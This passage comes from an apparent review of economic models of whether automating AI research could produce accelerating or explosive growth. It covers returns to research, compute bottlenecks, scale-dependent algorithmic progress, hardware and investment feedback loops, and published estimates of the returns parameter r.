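The truth may lie in between. Suppose that the effective compute needed for a useful test grows in proportion to A^s, so that s is 0 in Davidson's case and 1 in the skeptic's. The number of tests then grows as A^(1−s). With σ below 1, research effort eventually grows at the same rate, and self-sustaining acceleration requires

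r × (1−s) > 1

If r is 1.39, s has to be below 0.28, so each doubling of A can raise the effective compute needed for a test by at most about 21%. Chan and colleagues call for more data on how these requirements grow. They note that small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but also that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better.

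If tests a thousandth the size of a frontier run give reliable answers, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. To sustain an acceleration, the machines would have to keep finding ways to extrapolate from tests that are smaller relative to frontier runs as frontier models improved.

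Davidson finds evidence against the skeptic's view in the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, which left enough for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a leading company that raised its experiment budget as fast as its training budget could keep running as many near-frontier experiments while the worldwide total fell. The number of researchers was also rising, which could have compensated for fewer experiments.

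### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, says a key question in this debate is whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this for language model algorithms in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000.

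They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older versions. They measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the change from LSTMs (an older type of network) to Transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

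Much of the gap disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared the networks at different scales. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the new rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

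The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network), a tiny fraction of the size of leading models in 2023. A small change in the measured trend would greatly alter the result. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have made the LSTMs more competitive. They ran no experiments on training data, and they left out developments after 2023 and the training that teaches models to reason at length. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

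If the pattern holds, small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas. The Transformer would have looked like a useful improvement in a small experiment, with little sign that it would eventually reduce the compute needed by a factor of hundreds. Some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, and a laboratory that ran only small experiments to save compute would probably reject them.

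Scale dependence also means that some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a Transformer with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. It is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as companies train larger models, even if nobody improves the design. This apparent progress would stop if training compute stopped growing.

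Efficiency rose by an estimated factor of about 3,360 for models that grew along with available compute, or 2.1-fold each year. For small models, it rose by a factor of 76, or about 1.5-fold each year.

### Better algorithms on fixed training compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues replace the usual formula for capability, C = A × T, with an extreme case where algorithms need scale to be useful:

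C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose training compute, T, is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the smaller of the two and capability is limited to T². The usual model would give 100,000. If the laboratory then doubled its training compute to 200, capability would quadruple to 40,000, because the larger run would also make better use of the laboratory's existing algorithms.

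This breaks the feedback loop through capability. Once A exceeds T, greater algorithmic efficiency no longer raises capability, whatever the value of r. Machine researchers could still find better algorithms, but the laboratory would need larger training runs to gain capability from them. The research workforce would still grow only through advances that let existing models run on less computing power.

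Real algorithms are unlikely to stop helping so abruptly, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Companies may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute, which gave them little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of it. If compute stopped growing, machine researchers could turn to that problem, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift in the direction of research "directed technical change". Algorithms might then still improve rapidly on fixed hardware, but past data provide little evidence of how rapidly, because the companies with the most researchers have rarely had to work with fixed hardware.

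## Feedback through chips and investment

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may be unable to run enough experiments, or training runs large enough to make use of its best algorithms. AI systems could ease both limits by helping engineers design better chips and by raising the economic output that pays for them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in one model. They find that growth can become explosive, meaning that it heads for a finite-time singularity, even if no feedback loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

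### Two research sectors that help each other

The simplest version has two kinds of research, on software and on hardware. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, which earlier sections called A, and H the computing power that a dollar spent on chips buys. Better chips allow a laboratory to run more machine researchers on software problems, and better software does the same for a chip designer. The two growth rates are

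g_S = a S^(−β_S) H^(φ_S)

g_H = b H^(−β_H) S^(φ_H)

where a and b are constants. As before, each β measures how much harder research gets as its own field advances. Each φ measures a spillover from the other field: φ_S is the percentage by which software growth rises when H rises by 1%. (This φ has nothing to do with the φ that many economists write for 1−β.)

If hardware stood still, software growth would slow down, and the reverse is also true. But a 1% improvement in hardware allows software to advance by φ_S/β_S per cent before its growth falls back to the original rate. Each 1% of that software progress then allows hardware to advance by φ_H/β_H per cent. Growth accelerates if an improvement that goes around the whole circuit comes back larger than it started, which requires

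β_S β_H < φ_S φ_H

If β is 1 in software and 0.2 in hardware, their product is 0.2. With spillovers of 0.5 in each direction, growth accelerates because the product of the spillovers, 0.25, is greater than 0.2. With spillovers of 0.4, the product is only 0.16 and growth slows. A field where ideas get harder to find slowly can therefore compensate for one where they get harder to find quickly, but only if spillovers run in both directions, since their product is zero if either is missing.

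Machine researchers also help their own field, which offsets some of its diminishing returns. Let machines do a share f_S of software research and f_H of hardware research, and set λ to 1. Each β then falls by the automated share of its own field, and each spillover equals the automated share of the field that receives it. After some algebra, the condition becomes

f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1

The first term, f × r, is the strength of the feedback loop from partly automated software research. The hardware loop has the same form, and the total strength is the sum of the two.

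### Output that pays for more machines

Better chips do not help a laboratory that cannot afford to buy them, so the number of machine researchers also depends on investment. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, had already studied how investment feeds back into research when scientists use deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In their model, computers make scientists more productive without replacing them. With A now standing for technology in the whole economy and K for research capital such as computers, discoveries arrive at the rate

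dA/dt = B K^κ L^λ A^(1−β)

B is a constant, L is the number of researchers, and κ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to capital. The number of researchers grows with the population, at a rate n, while a constant share of output goes into new capital. The economy then settles at a growth rate of

g_A = [(κ+λ) / (β−κ)] n

Without capital, this is Jones's result, λn/β. Capital raises the numerator because it is another input. It also reduces the denominator, because new ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more capital that helps find further ideas. Population growth does not respond to discoveries in this way, so a shift from labour to capital in research can raise growth permanently.

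Besiroglu and colleagues illustrated the model with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.4. If κ is 0.02, capital accounts for about 5% of research spending and technology grows 0.9 times as fast as population. If κ is 0.2, capital accounts for a third of spending and technology grows twice as fast as population. From data on 151 image-recognition models, they estimated that research based on deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as ordinary American science and engineering. If all American R&D became this capital-intensive, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. They assumed that κ is smaller than β, which rules out an explosion.

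Davidson and colleagues let machines replace people as well, both in research and in the production of goods and services. Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output, Y, on chips. Over time, the stock of computing power then grows in proportion to H × Y, since Y determines how many dollars go into chips and H how much computing power each dollar buys. Machine labour also depends on how efficiently the software runs, so it grows in proportion to S × H × Y. The condition for explosive growth is

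f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Here f_Y is the share of tasks that machines do in producing goods and services. The subscript A refers to research on technology outside AI, such as medicine or manufacturing methods. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, and 1−α is the share that goes to labour.

Each term measures one path by which a 1% rise in machine labour leads to a further rise. In software research, that 1% rise increases effort by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S r_S per cent more efficient. The hardware term works in the same way.

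In production, the immediate gain in output is (1−α) f_Y per cent, because labour is only one of the inputs. Some of the extra output then goes into buildings and equipment, which raise output further, until the total gain reaches f_Y per cent. Research outside AI improves technology by f_A r_A per cent. The same build-up of capital magnifies the effect of this improvement on output, so f_A r_A is divided by 1−α.

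If the four terms add up to more than 1, an initial 1% increase in machine labour leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth keeps accelerating. If they add up to less than 1, the economy can still settle into steady growth, at a higher rate than without the feedback.

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 for software, on the assumption that efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of research effort. They use 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other technology, both from the work of Bloom and colleagues, and a labour share of 0.6. The condition then becomes

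f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

The table shows the share of tasks at which the sum reaches 1 if machines help only in the sectors named.

| Sectors where machines do some of the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| All except hardware research | 39% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Goods and services only | 100% |
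| Other research only | Impossible |

Hardware research, with returns of 5, reaches the threshold at 20% automation (0.2 × 5 = 1). Software research with returns of 1 reaches it only when machines do all the work, and even then growth would be exponential, not explosive. If machines do the same share of tasks everywhere, each percentage point of automation adds 0.0753 to the sum, so 13.3% automation is enough to reach the threshold.

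These thresholds depend heavily on the value of 5 for hardware. If it were 2.5, the share needed across all four sectors would rise from 13% to 20%, and if it were 1, the share would rise to 28%. The value of 5 comes from data on chip density, but the computing power that a dollar buys also depends on memory, networks, buildings and electricity, which might not improve as quickly. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in goods production, but the condition above implies that it counts five times as much.

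Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an earlier account based on mathematical work by two of the same authors, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, where AI helps make more chips of the existing kind. If r were certainly 5 for hardware, fully automating chip research would put that loop far above the threshold, so the 65% odds imply much more doubt about chip technology than that single value suggests.

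The higher odds for production fit an older result in growth theory. If machines could do all the work of producing machines, twice as many machines would produce new ones twice as fast, so their number could grow exponentially without new technology. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2025), Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

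Automation can raise growth substantially even below the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's steady growth rate. As with the subcritical software loop, the gains rise steeply near the threshold. In this model, automating 4% of tasks would raise growth by roughly two-fifths, while automating 12% would multiply it about ninefold.

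### How soon an explosion would come

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity in about six years. The software term alone reaches 1, and the other sectors add 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware research. If machines instead do 15% of the tasks in every sector, the singularity comes after about 16 years, and if they do 20%, it comes after about nine.

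| Automation | Sum of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 6 |

The explosion with the highest sum is not the fastest one. A likely reason is that AI software has been improving much faster than chips or the rest of the economy, so a loop that runs mainly through software takes effect sooner. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy with a sum barely above 1 could take many decades to reach the singularity.

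The simulation assumes that investment stays at a fixed share of output. That might be too cautious, since Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to make computing more profitable to invest in and so attract more investment. But the assumption also means that people keep saving and investing at the same rate however rich they become, and that money for chips turns into working machines without delay.

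It also assumes that the economy starts on a steady growth path, where software, hardware and output could keep growing at constant rates. Recent AI progress doesn't fit this assumption. The stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, far faster than chips have improved, because companies have devoted a growing share of the economy's resources to it. The number of AI researchers has grown quickly for the same reason. If those shares stopped rising, progress would probably slow before any new feedback could speed it up, and a simulation that treats recent rates as steady would give dates that are too early.

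### Automation has to keep spreading

The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1. This means that if machines do 13% of the tasks, a 1% rise in machine labour always adds 0.13% to the work done. With σ below 1 and a fixed automated share, the same 1% rise adds a smaller percentage as machine labour grows, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

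Davidson and colleagues show that an explosion remains possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough. The constant-elasticity function from the earlier sections gives an idea of how fast. For the feedback to keep its strength, the ratio of automated tasks to human ones, f/(1−f), has to grow at 1−σ times the growth rate of machine labour per person. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in machine labour per person requires a tenfold rise in that ratio.

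Growth becomes explosive when a 1% rise in machine labour adds 0.13% to the work done. The next table gives the share of tasks that machines must do in every sector to keep the effect at that level, with machine labour in units of human labour.

| Machine labour per unit of human labour | Share needed, σ = 0.5 | Share needed, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 100 | 80% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99.7% |

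The 13% threshold is therefore a poor guide to an economy with strong bottlenecks. At a σ of 0.5, the required share is already more than twice as high when machine labour equals human labour, and it keeps rising as machine labour grows relative to human labour. Because machine labour grows ever faster on the way to a singularity, automation has to speed up too. If people always kept 3% of the tasks, the feedback would fall below the threshold once machine labour reached about 7,000 times human labour, though output could have grown enormously by then.

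Davidson and colleagues regard bottlenecks of this kind as important. Their six-year simulation leaves them out.

### Building the machines

Davidson and colleagues' model assumes what share of tasks machines can do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how automation spreads as AI improves. It also calculates how the economy divides its income between consumption and investment, and its computing power between training and running AI systems. In both models, research on hardware and software makes computing power more productive. *GATE* predicts trillions of dollars of infrastructure spending and economic growth of 30% a year.

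*GATE* also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of chips or other capital quickly than slowly. A chipmaker that wants to double its output in one year instead of five, for instance, may have to pay construction crews overtime, outbid rivals for equipment and train inexperienced staff. The faster the economy grows, the fewer machines extra output buys, which weakens the financing loop when explosive growth would most depend on it. Some of this pressure already shows in prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that prices had risen in industries that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips.

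Adjustment costs can represent some delays, but factories and power stations take time to build however much is spent on them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between deciding on an investment and using the result is getting longer as projects grow. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, and would rather expand tenfold, see whether it is profitable, and then decide on the next step. If each tenfold step took two years, the three steps to a thousandfold expansion would take six, even if every step succeeded and money was always available.

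Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. They leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the loop through software.

### Paying for the machines

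Even if the construction industry could keep up, the money might run out. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. This averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. If spending started at that share and doubled every year while GDP stayed the same, it would exceed GDP after five years.

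Once the share of output spent on computing power stops rising, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve and output expands. Suppose a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year, the historical growth rate of chip density, and the economy grows by 2%. The stock of computing power would eventually grow by about 38% a year, compared with 230% recently. If AI raised economic growth to 5%, the stock would grow by about 42% a year. Closing much of the remaining gap would require economic growth far faster than any advanced economy has seen, or AI that also sped up chip research.

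Cunningham and colleagues describe the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Basil Halperin, a co-author of the explosion model, is preparing a paper on this problem titled *Running out of GDP*.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest that 4–5% is more reasonable. This forecast is very hard to reconcile with a singularity in six years, although it does not rule out a growth explosion later in the century.

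The economy-wide loop has been weak so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment comes from abroad. That increase came from spending, whereas the loop depends on AI making the economy more productive. Furman sees possible signs of this but calls them "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues also found small effects.

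A single company can grow much faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their version of the model can also represent one AI company's revenue. A better system attracts more customers, whose payments buy more chips for training the next one. If the company spends a constant share of revenue on training, this loop alone can sustain an acceleration without new algorithms, as long as doubling training compute more than doubles revenue.

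Their data allow a rough check. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Together, the last two have raised effective training compute about 13-fold a year. Each 1% rise in effective compute therefore went with only about a 0.4% rise in revenue, well short of the 1% that the investment loop would need. That loop could still make up for part of the weakness of the software loop. The comparison is crude. It understates the effect on revenue because customers take time to adopt new systems, and overstates it because revenue also grows as people find uses for existing systems. The industry as a whole also cannot grow by winning customers and chips from rivals, as a single company can.

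Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect AI to earn. This investment lets the supply of chips grow faster than revenue alone would allow, but it can also shrink. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that a growing share of the money is borrowed in ways that hide the real risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies may cut their investments sharply if they fail to generate revenue. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year, and further gains in capability would depend more on better algorithms.

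## Estimating the returns to AI research

Every condition for acceleration in the earlier sections depends on r, the returns to research. Researchers cannot observe r directly, so they estimate it by comparing how fast a type of software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Most central estimates for AI and related software lie between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of the threshold of 1 that applies when machines do all the research.

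### Dividing one growth rate by another

As shown earlier, steady growth in Jones's model requires λ g_R to equal β g_A, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

An economist can therefore calculate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ, β or δ. The rates must be continuously compounded, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10, and one that doubles every year grows at ln 2, or about 0.69.

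Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. They show that it works well when research effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small, because efficiency growth takes time to respond to a change in research effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort starts to triple every year after growing at half that rate. The ratio of efficiency growth to research effort growth is 0.5 at first, 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two, although r is 1 throughout. If λ and β are both 0.5, the ratio takes twice as long to recover.

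The ratio is therefore too low while progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down. Leading AI companies have expanded their staff very quickly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so estimates that use only data from since then may be too low.

### Measuring the growth of research effort

A laboratory's research effort combines staff, experiments and inference, which grow at different rates. Each input adds its own growth rate multiplied by its elasticity. If the laboratory divides its budget well, each elasticity equals the input's share of spending, as explained earlier, and the growth of effort is a weighted average:

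g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

S_L, S_E and S_K are the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiment compute and inference compute.

Cunningham and colleagues fill in this formula with the few figures available. Each year, headcounts at leading companies have grown two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Without figures for inference, they assume total effort triples each year. Algorithmic efficiency has grown at about the same rate, which gives the r of 1 used earlier.

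The missing inference figure may already affect estimates of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if its total research compute did not grow, this inference grew at a continuous rate of 9.2 a year. If inference accounted for an average of 5% of research spending over those months and the other inputs were tripling yearly, research effort would have grown at a rate of 1.50, compared with 1.10 when inference is left out. An estimated r of 1 would then fall to 0.73, unless efficiency had also started to improve faster.

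A laboratory could estimate the growth of its research effort without adding up inputs by subtracting the growth of prices from the growth of its total research spending. Suppose its budget quadruples in a year while wages rise by 10% and computing gets 30% cheaper. If two-thirds of the money goes to computing, average prices fall by about 19% and research effort rises 4.9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly and wages do not.

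### The estimate from computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. They measure how much each update raises its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, using data on how much stronger the program plays when it runs for longer. This gave them a detailed record of algorithmic efficiency from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

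Stockfish's efficiency fluctuated from week to week and jumped in 2020, when developers added neural networks. A smooth equation fits these data poorly, so Erdil and colleagues developed versions of Jones's equation in which progress varies at random and can jump. They estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. They warn that different assumptions about the randomness can substantially change estimates of λ, β and r.

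Chess may be a poor guide to AI research. Stockfish is a single program with a precise measure of success, and its developers can test a change by having two versions play each other. The estimate also partly measures the returns to experiments, because it counts tests, and every test uses computing power as well as a developer's idea.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

Much less data is available for other kinds of software. According to Epoch AI, the same researchers estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources). For each, they had only an average rate of efficiency improvement and the number of people publishing on the subject.

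Jones's equation has three unknown parameters, so estimating all of them requires efficiency figures for at least four dates. The researchers had only one average growth rate, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a broad range of plausible parameter values and gave more weight to those that fitted the observed rate. With only one observation, the starting range strongly influences the answer, and nobody can check whether the equation fits.

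The median estimates of the returns to research were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. None was significantly different from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower estimate from chess because the chess data are better.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the same approach with publication records for AI. They estimated an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The language estimate has a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, the only one of their three intervals that lies entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible both with progress that quickly fades and with progress that accelerates sharply. Chan and colleagues took the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in their worked example from these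 estimates. A single growth rate constrains the ratio of λ to β much more than it constrains either one, which helps explain how λ came out above 1, a 
result Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

Even a long record may not be enough to estimate the returns to research. A useful measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0), but Erdil and colleagues found that in practice there is often no such measure.

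### Estimates that add judgement

Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4. They started from Epoch AI's estimates, giving most weight to those for computer vision, and added a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm in one large survey became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Together, these rates suggest an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

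Eth and Davidson then allowed for improvements that most estimates omit, beyond more efficient training. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tool use, along with methods that make a trained model run faster, might together raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new capabilities might plausibly double it again. These factors are judgements, so the range of 1 to 4 is not a statistical interval. For a laboratory with fixed hardware, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, which is the range that applies to their question of whether software alone could sustain an acceleration.

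Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, which a later section describes. The table also includes Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns.

| Source | Subject | r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Publishing authors |
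| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Publication records |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Publication records |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2–1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Publication records |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Based on computer vision |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | – | 1–4 | Mixed, with judgement |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | 1 | – | Staff and computing power |
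| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Those for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, Epoch AI's and Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, and Eth and Davidson's reflects their own judgement. The three figures based on computer vision also probably rely on much of the same data, since there are few measurements of progress in that field. In one of these measurements, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. If research effort is held at the growth rate that gives an r of 1.4 for a nine-month halving time, this interval alone gives values of r from 0.5 to 3.2.

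### How fast algorithms have improved

Most of the disagreement about r for today's AI comes from the numerator. The figure of a threefold yearly improvement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which Cunningham and colleagues round up to three. Without the rounding, their r would be 0.9.

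This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use further training to teach the model to follow instructions and reason, and they may give it software tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that include these later stages. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold improvement a year, and Ho (2026) estimated a tenfold one. The 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' worked example is equivalent to an improvement of about 6.3-fold a year.

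Gundlach and colleagues' scale-dependent estimates are lower. Cunningham and colleagues summarise them as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest models.

The next table gives r for each of these rates. The middle column uses the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples | r if effort quadruples |
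|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.66 | 1.68 | 1.33 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.66 |

If research effort triples each year, the published rates of progress imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.1. Statistical uncertainty widens this range. The interval around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, which would put r between 0.6 and 3.3.

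The estimates also cover different periods. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, but the figures for staff and chips cover only the years since 2022, when both were growing exceptionally fast. If research effort grew more slowly over the longer period, r for that period is above 1. The tenfold estimate is more recent and includes more kinds of improvement, so it may fit the recent growth of effort better. But it also counts gains from better training data, and the effort figures leave out what companies spend on that data.

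Progress has varied even more between tasks. Eth and Davidson cite doubling times for training efficiency of 16 months in image recognition, four to six months in translation, four months in the board game Go and 25 days in the video game Dota. They give more weight to language models, which they consider most likely to automate research, and take six months as a reasonable doubling time for the efficiency of both training and running them. In the survey of algorithms in general, close to half the classes had barely improved over several decades.

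Progress looks much faster when measured by prices. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and spending more on training to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Tadepalli uses a hardware-adjusted figure of only about threefold a year, close to the rate for pretraining.

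### Counting the wrong researchers

When studies estimate r by counting authors, their results depend on which authors they include. Missing a constant fraction of the relevant researchers does not change the estimate, because only growth in the number of researchers matters, but the estimate does change if the missing researchers increase at a different rate from the rest.

Suppose a new field has 1,000 researchers and that number doubles in a year. The field also draws on the work of 9,000 people in neighbouring fields, whose number grows by 20% in the same year. If efficiency doubles over that year, r is 1 when an economist counts only the field's own researchers. If the economist counts everyone equally, the number of researchers grows by 28% and r is 2.8. Language models draw on other fields in this way. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which came largely from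 computer vision.

The same choice affects estimates that use company staff. Tadepalli cites staff growth of about 140% a year at leading AI companies and growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.3 with the narrow count and 5.3 with the broad one. A company that automates its own research would not necessarily benefit from the higher r. If much of its progress comes from ideas developed elsewhere, increasing its own research workforce a hundredfold raises the broad count by much less than that.

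Counting people also assumes that new researchers contribute as much as existing ones. If rapid hiring brings in less productive people, research effort grows more slowly than the headcount and the estimate of r is too low. Company headcounts include many people who do no research, so if companies have recently hired mostly salespeople and support staff, research effort has again grown more slowly than the headcount.

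### Labour alone and all inputs together

An r that includes every input measures how much progress a laboratory makes when its staff, experiments and inference grow together. In a software-driven acceleration, the laboratory gets more machine researchers but no more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that the returns to labour alone are lower.

Estimates of the returns to AI research can depend heavily on whether compute is counted as an input, as figures for OpenAI show. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute received about two-thirds of research spending. Weighted by these shares, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. If efficiency tripled each year, a continuous rate of 1.10, the returns to all inputs together were 1.10/1.15, or 0.96. An economist who counted only staff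 would get 1.10/0.85, or 1.29, and might conclude that machine researchers could sustain an acceleration.

That conclusion is wrong if labour contributes in proportion to its share of the budget, which is a third. The returns to adding labour while holding experiment compute fixed would then be only 0.32, a quarter of the estimate from staff numbers. That estimate is too high because it counts progress from the extra computing power as a return to labour.

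The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year while effort tripled, the corrected estimate would be only 0.7. The correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. It would lower the estimates too much if machine researchers could find good substitutes for experiments, or if better algorithms made experiments cheaper.

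This also makes comparisons between AI and computer hardware misleading. Eth and Davidson cite an r of about 5 for the chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, but that figure is based on research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

### Other sources of error

Growing computing power can also raise estimates of r because each increase in scale may have given researchers new, easy improvements that nobody had looked for at smaller scales. Eth and Davidson suggest that these would stop appearing if computing power stopped growing, so the difficulty of finding ideas would increase faster than historical data imply.

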